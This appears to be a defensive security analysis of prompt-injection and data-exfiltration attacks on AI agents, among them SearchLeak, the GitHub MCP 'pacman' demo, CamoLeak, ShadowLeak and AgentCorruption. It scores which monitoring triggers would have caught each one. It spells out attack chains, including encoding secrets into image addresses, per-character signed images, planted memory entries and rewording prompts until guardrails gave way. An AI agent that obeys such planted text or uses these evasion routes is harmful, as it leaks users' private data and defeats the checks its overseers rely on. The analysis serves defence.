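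The delay came from streaming, in which an app displays an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The filter cleaned the answer only once it was complete, but the browser acted on each piece as it arrived. A check is therefore useful only if it happens before any part of the answer is displayed. Software can hold the whole answer until the check is done or check each piece before releasing it. Varonis recommends cleaning the output at the moment of rendering.

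The route for getting data out was nearly the same as in EchoLeak. The browser's list of allowed domains included Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that a visitor supplies. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when a flaw is reported, it also looks for variants. SearchLeak suggests how hard that is with a long list of domains, since any service on the list that fetches outside addresses can be used to send data out. Varonis advises companies to review their own lists for such services.

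The two cases also received different scores on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, though it also rated the flaw critical on its own scale. The database's assessment of EchoLeak and Microsoft's assessment of SearchLeak agree on every basic factor except whether the user has to do something, so SearchLeak's need for a click accounts for the one-point difference between them.

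The click in SearchLeak gave the user less protection than the one in the Slack demonstration, where the secret was visible in the link's address before the user clicked. In SearchLeak, the user clicked before Copilot had searched for anything, and the link led to a real Microsoft site. A careful user might have noticed a long, encoded query in the address, but many legitimate links look like that too.

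### When the attacker writes the user's request

A link to Copilot's search page can include a query, so that opening the link brings up a ready-made search. Copilot treated this text as instructions and ran them at once, although the user had typed nothing. The text came from the real user's browser, in a legitimate session, through the field meant for the user's own words. Software that labels text by its author would therefore have marked it as the user's, the most trusted label.

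The planted instruction therefore looked like the user's own request, so a trigger based on who wrote the text would not have fired. A label based on how the text arrived would work better. The page could distinguish a query that came with a link from one that somebody typed, then put the linked query in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter. People who use bookmarks or shared links for ordinary searches would have to press one extra key, and some users would press Enter without reading.

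Microsoft (2026) describes a related route in a guide to detecting prompt abuse. In its invented scenario, a finance analyst opens a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. An attacker has hidden instructions at the end of the link's address, in a part that browsers never send to the website, and the tool includes the full address in its prompt. The analyst gets a biased summary, but no data leaves the company. Software could label the address as untrusted here because the user's request is separate from the hidden text, whereas in SearchLeak the link supplied the whole request.

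SearchLeak would not set off the task-mismatch trigger either, because the attacker wrote the request. The prompt told Copilot to search the mailbox and put an email's title into an image address, and Copilot did so. Only someone who knew that the user had just meant to open a link could have seen the mismatch. Varonis advises users to report any email searches that Copilot starts unasked. This is sensible for an investigation, but the user sees Copilot working for only a moment before the data leaves.

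It is unclear whether a detector examined the prompt. Varonis was surprised that the method worked in the enterprise product, which supposedly has additional guardrails, but doesn't say whether they included a classifier. Copilot's audit log has one flag for injections in the items that Copilot reads and another for jailbreak attempts (attempts to make a model break its rules) in a user's prompt. SearchLeak's text could have triggered neither flag, because it was not in a document and users are allowed to ask Copilot to search their own mail. But the prompt was much less subtle than the EchoLeak email, because it openly asked for an image address built from private data. Varonis tells security teams to look for links that contain this kind of instruction, and a mail filter could do so before the user clicks.

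### The two attacks compared

| Trigger | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Silent | Cannot tell | Varonis does not report whether a detector checked the prompt |
| 2. Untrusted text in context | In time, 3 steps | Silent, if labels depend on the author | The SearchLeak text came through the user's own query field |
| 3. Task mismatch | In time, 2 steps | Silent | The SearchLeak attacker wrote the request |
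| 4. New destination | In time, 2 steps | In time, 2 steps | Both addresses contained the attacker's server |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | In time, 2 steps | In time, 2 steps | Both addresses contained private data |
| 6. Wider audience | Silent | Silent | Copilot showed the answer only to the user |
| 7. Changed component | Silent | Silent | No component changed |
| 8. Unusual action or rate | Silent | Silent | One search and one image are normal use |

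The verdicts for triggers 4 and 5 depend on a check that reads the complete address before the browser does. If the software labeled text that arrives in a link, trigger 2 would change from "silent" to "in time" on SearchLeak, with a lead of four steps. No similar change would help trigger 3, unless the software ignored the prompt and inferred what the user wanted from the click alone.

The exit triggers were more reliable because both attackers had to get the data out. An attacker can get in through an email, a shared file, a link or many other routes, and each may look different to the software. But if the theft depends on a web address, that address must lead to the attacker and carry something private. Exit checks have much less time to work, though, and they can't help against a hijack that does its harm without sending data out.

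Microsoft has since added a data-loss rule based on the outside-sender signal, which stops Copilot from using external email, including messages already in the mailbox. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) compares this rule with a feature of Microsoft's email security product that blocks prompt injections before they reach a mailbox. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak at step 2, however innocent the email looked, but it also prevents Copilot from answering questions about customers' messages. The email filter would have had to recognise the same disguised wording that Microsoft's earlier classifier missed.

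Neither feature would have treated SearchLeak's prompt as a stranger's text if the user had received the link in a chat. The data-loss rule might still have protected some data by accident, because the login codes Varonis used as an example usually arrive in emails from outside services.

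## Which signals were present when a GitHub agent published private data?

In both Copilot attacks, the data had to reach a server that the attacker controlled, so the server's address could reveal the attack. If an agent can publish text, the attacker doesn't need such a server and can read the data on the public page. Invariant Labs showed this in May 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and GitHub's official MCP server, using demonstration repositories. There are no known victims.

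GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone on GitHub can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. To change a project, a contributor usually opens a pull request, a proposed edit that the owner can accept or reject. The MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests with the user's access.

The demonstration ran as follows:

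1. The user asks Claude to look at the issues in a public repository called pacman and address them.
2. Claude reads the issues, including one that the attacker planted.
3. Claude opens the user's private repositories.
4. Claude proposes a pull request that adds what it found to the public repository.
5. GitHub publishes the pull request.

The planted issue appeared to come from an admirer who wanted the project's README (its introductory page) to give the author more credit. The resulting pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

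The harm point is step 5, because everyone can see a pull request in a public repository, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. The owner could still reject the edit, but the data would already be public. The data may become public slightly earlier, because an agent usually saves the edited file to a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) before it opens the pull request, and the branches of a public repository are public too. A check should therefore cover every call that writes to a public repository.

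### A harmful sequence of permitted calls

Invariant calls this a toxic agent flow, in which planted text triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. Coding agents routinely read issues, open private files and create pull requests. The user had connected the server and was allowed to do all three, and the server carried out each call correctly. Invariant contrasts toxic agent flows with tool poisoning, in which the tool itself is compromised.

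Invariant therefore argues that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching its server, and that any agent using the server is affected, whatever its model. Some models will refuse the planted request, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case, but that doesn't protect people using other models.

A list of approved tools does not help either. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, akhilesharora points out that such a list allows every call in the attack, because the user had approved the tool that creates pull requests. The harm depends on which repositories the calls target and in what order.

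Willison had worried that people would create the lethal trifecta by combining several MCP servers. GitHub's server supplied all three parts by itself.

In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of a tool that searches for toxic flows before an attack happens. It models the possible sequences of tool calls and records how trustworthy each tool's data is, how sensitive that data is and whether the tool could leak it. According to GitHub (2025), the server's toolsets for repositories and pull requests alone contain 27 tools, which gives 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible subsets before counting the order of calls. But the analysis only has to find a path from a tool that reads strangers' text, through one that reads private data, to one that writes in public.

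An agent connected to both a public and a private repository probably has such a path, whether or not anyone is attacking it. To stop a particular theft, software has to monitor the agent's calls as they happen.

### Scoring the session

| Trigger | First fires | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Never, with many common detectors | None | Silent, according to Invariant |
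| 2. Untrusted text in context | Step 2 | 3 steps | In time |
| 3. Task mismatch | Step 3 | 2 steps | In time, if the request covers only the repository it names |
| 4. New destination | Never | None | Silent |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | Never, for a credential scan | None | Silent, unless software compares the text with private files |
| 6. Wider audience | Step 4 | 1 step | In time |
| 7. Changed component | Never | None | Silent |
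| 8. Unusual action or rate | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot tell |

The only evidence here that many off-the-shelf detectors miss the attack is one sentence in Invariant's report, which names no detectors and gives no figures. The claim is plausible because the planted text was polite and asked for a kind of edit that real contributors also suggest. However, the text also said that the author did not care about privacy, which a good detector might have flagged.

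The untrusted-text signal was clear, because the issue came from outside the project and GitHub records who wrote each issue and whether that person has permission to change the repository. But the user had asked the agent to deal with issues in a public repository, so reading text from strangers was part of its task.

Whether the agent's edit went beyond its task depends on how software interprets the request. In Invariant's general description of the attack, the user only asks the agent to have a look at the open issues, so any edit would go beyond the request. In Invariant's demonstration, the user also asked Claude to "address them", so adding a chapter about the author was, on a literal reading, a way of addressing an issue. The agent also opened repositories other than the one the user named, which is a firmer sign of a mismatch. Software can detect this by comparing repository names,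 without judging whether the edit was a sensible response.

In *Detecting Autonomous Chaos*, Mehta (2025) re-enacted the attack for the security company Straiker to test AlignmentCheck, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs that it has left its task. The monitor flagged the agent for human review when it moved to read the README files, before it had published any data. But the monitor's written explanation described the reading as aligned with the task of addressing the issue, so a reviewer would have received the alert in time but with a reason to dismiss it.

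Mehta criticises this alert because it did not connect the private files to the later public edit. No alert at step 3 could have done so, since the agent had not yet proposed the edit. Straiker's own product, which Mehta presents as the better choice, raises an alarm when it detects both the private read and the creation of the pull request. That alarm comes in time only if the product holds the pull request for checking before GitHub creates it.

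The new-destination trigger did not fire because the data went to the user's own repository, which the user had named in the request, on a service the agent was already using. The attacker did not have to receive anything. The exit check that worked best on EchoLeak and SearchLeak would have found nothing unusual here.

The wider-audience trigger, which did not fire in the Slack and Copilot cases, fired at step 4. It depends on only two facts, that some of the material came from a private repository and that the edit would appear in a public one, and GitHub records both. Even a crude version that only distinguishes public from private places would have worked. The trigger works the same way whether the private fact is a password, a salary or the name of an unreleased project.

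Whether trigger 5 fires depends on what counts as sensitive. A scan for credentials would miss a salary or a plan to emigrate. Software could compare the outgoing text with the private files the agent has just read, and that check might fire at step 4, but it would have to recognise facts the model had reworded. akhilesharora says the filter in his tool, Herkos, blocks copied lines even after changes in spacing or capital letters, but he warns that paraphrasing or encoding the text defeats it.

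No tool had changed, so trigger 7 had nothing to detect. Trigger 8 is harder to judge because a demonstration account has no history for comparison. A few file reads and one pull request are a normal amount of work for a coding agent. On a real account, the agent might have been opening those private repositories for the first time, and a check for first-time access could then have fired at step 3.

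Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, also published in May 2025, describes a similar theft with almost the opposite signals, which researchers demonstrated against Duo, the assistant built into GitHub's rival GitLab. The researchers hid instructions in a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about a file there, Duo took source code from a private project, encoded it and put it in the address of an image. The user's browser then requested the image from the attacker's server. The new destination signal would have been present because the address pointed to that server, but the wider audience signal would have been absent because Duo showed its answer only to the user. GitLab fixed the leak by preventing Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside domains. That fix would not have protected the pacman user, whose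 data never left GitHub.

### The one-repository rule

Invariant proposed a rule that allows an agent to access only one repository per session. Its published example is a short program for Guardrails, Invariant's software for checking tool calls, and it works as follows:

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Raises a violation if all the conditions below hold |
| 2 | Takes any two tool calls in the session, one earlier and one later |
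| 3 | Requires the earlier call to be on a list of repository actions |
| 4 | Requires the later call to be on such a list too |
| 5 | Is satisfied if the two calls name different repositories |
| 6 | Is also satisfied if they name different owners |

The last two lines are alternatives, and both are needed because two people can own repositories with the same name. The rule fires at the first call *j* for which some earlier call *i* has (*oᵢ*, *rᵢ*) ≠ (*oⱼ*, *rⱼ*), where *oᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the owner and repository in the *i*th listed call. The agent may therefore use only the first repository it accesses.

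In the demonstration, the earlier call read the issues in pacman, and the later call opened a private repository. The rule would have blocked step 3, two steps before the harm point, so no private file would have entered the model's context. Applying the rule doesn't require recognising the planted text, interpreting the user's request or knowing which repository is private. However, it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

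One of the rule's gaps affects the demonstration itself. A search across all of a user's repositories does not name a specific repository, so lines 5 and 6 have nothing to compare. If the list of actions leaves out such searches, an agent could use one to learn the names of private repositories and publish them in pacman without opening a second repository. In the demonstration, the rule would have kept the salary private, but the project names could still have leaked.

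Public repositories also contain private material. Documentation for GitHub's server on pkg.go.dev, a site for software written in Go, lists draft releases, unpublished security advisories and security alerts among the items outsiders can't see even when the repository is public. An attacker could plant an issue telling an agent to copy an unpublished advisory into a public comment. The rule would not trigger, because the agent would not leave the repository.

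Invariant had a commercial interest in its two main recommendations, permission controls and continuous monitoring, because it promoted its own products for both. Snyk, another security company, has since acquired it. The rule is simple enough for other developers to build without buying anything. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that tools of this kind are not a complete fix. A user can also give the agent an access token (a credential that limits what it may open) for the public repository alone, so it cannot open the private data even if it follows the planted text.

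### Following private text instead of repository names

Microsoft uses nearly the same attack to explain its information-flow labels. Their rule is narrower and bars an agent from posting publicly without review when its context contains both untrusted and private text. In the pacman session, the software would label the context untrusted at step 2, when Claude read the issue, and private at step 3. It would then block the pull request at step 4 or ask the user about it.

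This warns one step later than the one-repository rule, after private data has entered the context, but it lets an agent work across several private repositories, or several public ones, without interruption. The labels would also cover the unpublished advisory, because GitHub's server marks it as private even in a public repository.

The labels can still cause unnecessary stops. When a search returns results from many repositories, the server gives the whole list one label, which is private if any result is private. According to the documentation, once the results share a context, the agent can copy any of them anywhere. That is a safe assumption, but a broad search could prevent an agent from posting a harmless public comment later.

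Microsoft and GitHub have built working versions, but a user has to switch on the labels in the server's settings and then enable an experimental feature in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, to enforce them. Microsoft says the agent's support does not yet cover every tool.

### What GitHub's secret scanner catches

In August 2025, three months after Invariant's report, GitHub began scanning the inputs of all tool calls that its hosted MCP server makes to public repositories. If the scanner finds an exposed secret, it blocks the call by default and explains why. The user can remove the secret or, in most cases, go ahead anyway. GitHub presents the feature partly as a defence against planted instructions that trick agents into pasting credentials into public text.

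The scanner would have examined the pull request's text at step 4, early enough to block the call. If one of the private files had contained a password for a cloud service and Claude had copied it, the scanner could have stopped the leak. But GitHub's documentation describes its targets as secrets "such as tokens, keys and credentials". Many credentials have a recognisable format, whereas a salary is just a number and a plan to move abroad is an ordinary sentence, so the scanner would have let the demonstration's pull request through.

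When GitHub launched the feature, it said the feature would not stop leaks of other kinds of data. It has since extended the protection to private repositories that have its paid security product. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) also made checks for secrets generally available to agents, which can run them before saving a change or opening a pull request. These checks happen earlier, but they still cover only credentials, and the user has to ask for them.

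### What the confirmation prompts would have shown

Claude Desktop's default confirmation prompts gave the user a chance to stop the attack, unless they had chosen "Always Allow". A prompt that displays the tool and its inputs would have offered the following clues:

| Step | Content of the prompt | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A request to read issues in pacman | None, because the user had asked for this |
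| 3 | A request to read a file in a private repository | The user had not mentioned that repository |
| 4 | A request to write to pacman, with the text of the edit | The text contains the user's salary and plans |

The user has the best chance of noticing the attack at the step 3 prompt, which is short and names a private repository that the user knows has nothing to do with the request. The evidence at step 4 is much stronger, but the user has to read the whole edit to find it. Someone who has asked an agent to address a list of issues expects a pull request and may approve it after glancing at the title.

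A standing permission can remove the better clue, the prompt at step 3. The agent uses the same tool to read files in pacman and in private repositories, so if "Always Allow" applies to a tool, a user who accepts it for pacman also accepts it for every private repository. The prompt would still appear only if the permission covered one repository at a time.

With Microsoft's labels, the user sees a prompt only when an action breaks a policy. The prompt can show where the untrusted text came from or who would gain access to the private data. In the pacman session, the user would have seen one prompt, at step 4, about publishing private material.

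### Hiding strangers' issues from the agent

Since December 2025, GitHub's server has also removed invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, to keep planted text away from the model. This would not have changed the planted issue in pacman, because its text was visible.

An optional lockdown mode goes further and hides public-repository issues from the agent if the people who wrote them lack permission to change the project. It would have kept the planted issue from Claude at step 2, but it would also have hidden ordinary users' bug reports, which are the reason many projects accept public issues. When someone proposed such a filter in 2025, DevClass called it "interesting but crude". GitHub's guidance lists issue triage, the sorting of incoming reports, among the tasks for which developers may need to switch lockdown off.

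GitHub offers a more flexible filter in Agentic Workflows, a newer product in which an agent responds automatically to events such as a new issue. In public repositories, the agent by default can read only content that meets a set level of trust, such as an issue by a project member. A maintainer can let a stranger's issue through by adding a label after reading it. A separate setting limits which repositories the agent may access, but by default it allows every repository that the agent's token can open. Invariant's rule instead restricts movement between repositories, regardless of who wrote the content.

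In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs published GitLost, a demonstration that used this opening. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a planted issue disguised as a request from a company's sales leadership. The agent could read both public and private repositories, and it posted the contents of a private README in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails initially blocked the attack, but the researchers varied their wording until the agent complied. SecurityWeek does not report whether the filter on authors was active.

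GitLost had the two most useful signals from the pacman case, the crossing into a private repository and the move to a wider audience. But the workflow ran without a user present, so there was no confirmation prompt to display them. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that Noma suggested adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing access keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added one.

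## Which hijacks did their harm where the usual checks could not see it?

In the GitHub cases, one company held all the records needed for a check. Other hijacks did their harm where the usual checks did not cover it. Data left through an address the product already trusted, or from the AI provider's own servers. Attackers also took an agent's credentials and used them elsewhere, or planted text that took effect in a later session. All five attacks below are researchers' demonstrations from 2025 and 2026.

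### An address the product already trusted

EchoLeak got around a list of allowed domains by using a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses. In 2025, Noma Labs and Legit Security each found another way to defeat such lists. Noma's attack, ForcedLeak, targeted Agentforce, the agent platform of Salesforce, where companies store customer records. Legit's attack, CamoLeak, targeted GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code on GitHub's website.

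| Step | ForcedLeak | CamoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker fills in a company's public web form for new customers | The attacker opens a pull request with a hidden comment |
| 2 | An employee asks Agentforce to process the submission | A user asks Copilot Chat to explain the pull request |
| 3 | The agent collects other customer data | Copilot reads a private repository that the user can open |
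| 4 | The agent prepares a request with the data in its address | Copilot writes an answer that contains many images |
| 5 | The request reaches the attacker's server | The browser requests the images through GitHub, which fetches them from the attacker's server |

Step 5 is the harm point in both.

SecurityWeek reports that ForcedLeak could easily have gone unnoticed because a domain that Salesforce trusted had expired. An attacker could have registered the domain and received the data there. A check for new destinations that relied on the trusted list would not have raised an alert, because the domain was still on it. The news site Salesforce Ben quotes Noma's warning that an expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control".

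Approving a domain by name fails when its owner changes, just as approving a tool by name fails when the tool changes. Trigger 7 doesn't cover domains, but if it did, it would have given the earliest warning in this case. Salesforce could have checked the registration of every domain on its list each day and removed any that lapsed, before an attacker had filled in a form.

Two weaker signals came during the session. The form's text came from a stranger, which gave a lead of three steps, and processing one new contact doesn't normally require other customers' data, which gave a lead of two. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma's view that the model could not distinguish legitimate data in its context from instructions that should come only from trusted sources. Salesforce's software could identify which text had arrived through a public form, so it could have applied that distinction outside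 the model.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had regained the domain and begun to block agent output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones. The advice to customers included searching existing submissions for unusual text, since a planted submission can sit in the database until an employee asks about it. The fix is sensible, but it depends on somebody keeping the list up to date, and it does not stop attackers from planting text in submissions. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records that Capsule Security later found other flaws, since patched by Salesforce, that let attackers take company data from Agentforce through public forms.

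GitHub had a stronger control than a list of allowed domain names. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that GitHub's pages load images only from GitHub's own domains. GitHub fetches images from elsewhere through a relay that accepts only addresses GitHub has signed in advance. A model can't forge the signature, so it can't do what Copilot did in EchoLeak and put a secret in an image address.

Legit's researcher got around this by obtaining signed addresses beforehand, one for each character. Copilot then arranged the images so that the order of the requests spelled out the private text. In the tests, this method revealed the description of an unpatched vulnerability from a private project and an access key that Copilot had searched for in the user's code.

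The trigger for sensitive content would not have fired, even in software that read every address in full, because no single address contained private data. The new-destination trigger would not have fired in the browser either, because the browser contacted only GitHub. GitHub's relay had the real destination's address, but it fetches pictures from all over the web, so one more unfamiliar server would hardly have stood out.

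CamoLeak left a different trace, which was the number of images in the answer. It needed one image for every character, so a 40-character key took 40 images, whereas EchoLeak needed only one image in total. Software that counted the images in an answer could have stopped CamoLeak at step 4. This check is a form of trigger 8, which did not fire in the Slack and Copilot attacks. It could have worked even if Copilot displayed its answer piece by piece, because a limit of ten images would have let out only ten characters, too few to make most keys usable.

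The earliest signal was the hidden comment, which GitHub stored from the moment the attacker posted it. The lead time lasted until someone asked Copilot about the pull request. The repository's owner received the usual notification without the hidden text, and the images were invisible to the person using Copilot. Hidden comments are an official GitHub feature, so their presence alone is weak evidence, but a hidden comment addressed to an AI model is much more suspicious.

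Legit reported the problem in June 2025, and by 14 August GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images. This prevents data from leaking through images, whatever their addresses contain. It doesn't by itself prevent the simpler attack Legit tried first, which requires the user to click a link containing encoded data. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classes CamoLeak as an incident with realised harm, but Legit describes only its own tests.

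### Traffic from the provider's servers

In CamoLeak, the user's browser still made the requests, so the user's company could at least have recorded a burst of traffic to GitHub. ShadowLeak left the company no traffic to record. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes gathering information for a report. The user had connected Deep Research to Gmail and the web.

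1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions, which may be invisible.
2. The user asks for research on the day's emails about a new employee, and the agent reads the planted email along with a genuine one from the HR department.
3. The agent picks out the employee's name and address and encodes them.
4. The agent proposes to open a web address that includes the encoded details.
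5. OpenAI's servers send the request to the attacker.

Companies usually watch for leaks with web gateways, browser policies and software on employees' computers. These all monitor traffic that starts on the company's side, but the request at step 5 started in OpenAI's cloud. The user saw no warning either, because ChatGPT displayed nothing and asked for no confirmation. Radware also found that the agent could open any address, although ChatGPT restricted which addresses it would load images from.

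Radware's failed attempts suggest that some of the warning signals in OpenAI's systems worked. The agent refused the first, plainly worded requests. When the researchers disguised the purpose better, the agent marked the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. In later attempts, it opened the address but left out the personal details. The attack became reliable only when the researchers got the model to encode the details first, because the software that ran the tool call then received a string with no readable personal data. That version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

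The new-destination signal was present at step 4, one step before the harm point, but OpenAI's restrictions did not act on it consistently. The sensitive-content trigger did not fire because the content was already encoded when it was checked. OpenAI's later test of exact addresses would probably have caught this request without decoding it.

Failed requests were another possible signal. Radware's email told the agent to keep trying if the address did not open, because OpenAI's restrictions blocked only some attempts. David C hoped failed calls like these would expose attackers, and here they could occur in the victim's own session, where OpenAI could see them. Radware doesn't say how many attempts the final version needed, so the verdict on trigger 8 is "cannot tell".

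The task mismatch in Radware's example is not clear-cut. The user asked the agent to check every source that might have information about the new employee, and the planted email presented the attacker's web address as such a source. The request therefore covered opening a link from an email, but not sending the employee's home address to the site. To detect the mismatch, software would have had to recognise that opening this link also meant sending data.

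The customer could have seen only the earliest signal, the email itself, which may have arrived hours before the user's request. Radware suggests that companies strip invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this much less effective than monitoring whether the agent's actions still fit the user's goals. Radware was recruiting testers for its own agent-protection product when it gave this advice. More importantly, a customer can monitor those actions only if OpenAI shares them while the agent is working. OpenAI had more time to run checks than in most hijacks, since a 10-second check would barely lengthen a job that takes at least five minutes.

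Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### Credentials used outside the agent

The checks that OpenAI could have made on Deep Research all depended on the agent carrying out the theft itself. In AgentCorruption, which Zenity Labs published on 8 October 2026, the agent only had to hand over its credentials. The target was Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on which companies run their own agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, sets out the chain:

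1. The attacker asks an agent that is open to the public to send its credentials to an outside server.
2. The agent obtains temporary credentials from a service inside its own virtual machine.
3. The agent prepares a request that contains them.
4. The request reaches the attacker's server.
5. The attacker uses the credentials on another computer to reach the company's other agents.

Unlike in the earlier cases, the attacker was the agent's user and needed no planted email or issue. They misused access that belonged to the company that ran the agent. The harm point is step 5 because the company could still cut off the stolen credentials after step 4, though an attacker might use them within seconds.

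The damage at step 5 depended on the role, the set of permissions attached to the credentials. AWS's default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. With it, Zenity's researchers could download the agents' source code, call internal agents, read private conversations and collect keys to connected services. Giving each agent its own narrow role would have limited the damage to one agent. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also warned that the role created by AWS's starter toolkit was a significant risk.

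The earliest signal was the attacker's message, which openly asked for credentials. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* describes a rule that the company running the agent can apply to its own logs to detect such messages. The rule lets the message through and alerts an analyst, who then has to read the prompt, check whether the agent had tools that could carry it out, and look for use of the credentials elsewhere. This review is quick enough to limit the damage, because the credentials last for hours, but probably too slow to prevent the first theft.

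Software could have held the request at step 3 because it was going to an unfamiliar server and contained credentials, which have a recognisable format. Blocking one tool would not have been enough, since the researchers succeeded with both a web-request tool and a command-line tool, and Zenity says any tool that can send traffic out would work.

Whether the task-mismatch trigger fires depends on whose task the software compares the agent's actions with. The agent did exactly what the person in the chat had asked, as Copilot did in SearchLeak. But a company has no reason to want its website's customer-service agent to fetch cloud credentials, so a check against the company's stated purpose for the agent would have fired at step 2.

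After step 4, nothing more happened in the agent's session, so only the cloud account's records could show the attack. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes a second rule, which flags calls that an agent's role does not normally make. It would probably have fired when the researchers downloaded source code. However, it ignores calls to AgentCore itself, because agents make those all the time, so it would probably have missed the AgentCore calls that the researchers used to read conversations and run other agents. The rule fires only after the first misuse has happened, so trigger 8 is late.

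Zenity reported the access to credentials to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS made new agents use a stricter version of the credential service, which made the first step harder. In April, AWS closed Zenity's first report as "informative". The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, the role no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets. AWS told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Slack had given a similar answer about its search.

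Zenity sells security software for AgentCore and so benefits from attention to the problem. But AWS did narrow the role, and Unit 42 had also criticised the default permissions.

### Instructions that waited for a later session

The stolen credentials could also be used to change other agents' long-term memory, the stored notes that an agent reads in later conversations. Cornelißen considers this the most unpleasant part of the attack. Zenity's researchers planted entries that made an agent open an address they controlled before every answer and follow whatever instructions it found there. The entries would remain after the credentials expired, which would happen within hours.

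The attack then continued without the credentials:

1. The attacker writes an entry into an agent's memory.
2. A user starts a conversation, and software adds the entry to the model's context.
3. The agent proposes to open the attacker's address.
4. The agent reads the attacker's current instructions.
5. The agent carries them out.

The harm point is step 5 at the latest, but the harm depends on what the attacker puts at the address that day. A scan of the memory entry could therefore find only an instruction to open a web page. The attacker could leave a harmless page at the address for weeks and change it later.

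The user has no reason for suspicion, because they are talking to the company's familiar agent and the conversation contains no email or file from a stranger. Software that monitors only the current session has the same problem, because the memory entry is among the agent's own notes, which most designers would treat as trusted, and the evidence of who put it there is in another session or in the cloud account's records. The untrusted-text trigger would fire only if every memory entry kept a permanent label showing its source. Microsoft's information-flow labels would do this if they stayed with the entry in storage.

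An earlier Zenity demonstration against ChatGPT shows where such a label would help most. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*, an injected email let the researchers plant "malicious memories" that could compromise future sessions. ChatGPT read the email and stored the memory in the same session, so software could have held or labelled the new entry at that moment. In AgentCorruption, the researchers wrote directly to the memory with valid credentials. There, it would have helped to record which agent's role made the change, since one agent rarely has a reason to rewrite another's notes.

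That change to memory was the earliest signal, and it could have come days before the harm. The company could have seen it if it logged such changes, and AWS could have seen it too. Comparing memories with past conversations would have been less reliable, because the same permissions let the researchers alter the conversation history.

The new-destination trigger fires at step 3 in the first conversation, two steps before the harm point. But if nobody acts on the alert and the software counts an address as familiar once it has been used, the trigger will not fire in any later conversation. An attacker could wait for the address to become familiar before using it to steal anything. Software should therefore record an address as familiar only after someone has approved it.

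Task mismatch is a more reliable warning signal, because the assistant opens the same outside page before answering every question, and it is hard to see how any of the questions calls for that. The signal appears at step 3 of each conversation.

AWS's narrower role should make this kind of planting harder, though Zenity's list of the removed permissions doesn't specifically mention writing to memory. Changing the role would not remove entries an attacker had already planted, so a company that suspects an attack has to search each agent's memory as well as replace its credentials.

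### Did any trigger work in all four places?

The numbers give the lead time in steps before step 5, the harm point in every case.

| Trigger | ForcedLeak | CamoLeak | ShadowLeak | AgentCorruption | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| 2. Untrusted text in context | In time, 3 | In time, 3 | In time, 3 | In time, 4 | In time, 3, if memory keeps its origin |
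| 3. Task mismatch | In time, 2 | In time, 2 | In time, 1, but weak | Silent, unless software uses the company's purpose | In time, 2 |
| 4. New destination | Silent with a trusted list | Silent in the browser | In time, 1 | In time, 2 | In time, 2, in the first conversation |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | In time, 1 | Silent | Silent, unless software decodes the data | In time, 2 | Cannot tell |
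| 6. Wider audience | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Cannot tell |
| 7. Changed component | Silent, unless it covers domains | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| 8. Unusual action or rate | Cannot tell | In time, 1, if software counts images | Cannot tell | Late | In time, 4, if logs record the change |

Only the untrusted-text trigger could have fired in time in every case. In AgentCorruption it was useless by itself, because every message to a public agent comes from someone the company has not vouched for, and the trigger would fire on each customer's first question.

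The exit triggers worked less well in these three cases than in the Microsoft cases. In ForcedLeak, the address could use a trusted domain. CamoLeak's addresses contained no data, and ShadowLeak's contained data that software could not read. An attacker who knows which feature an exit trigger detects can often design an attack without it.

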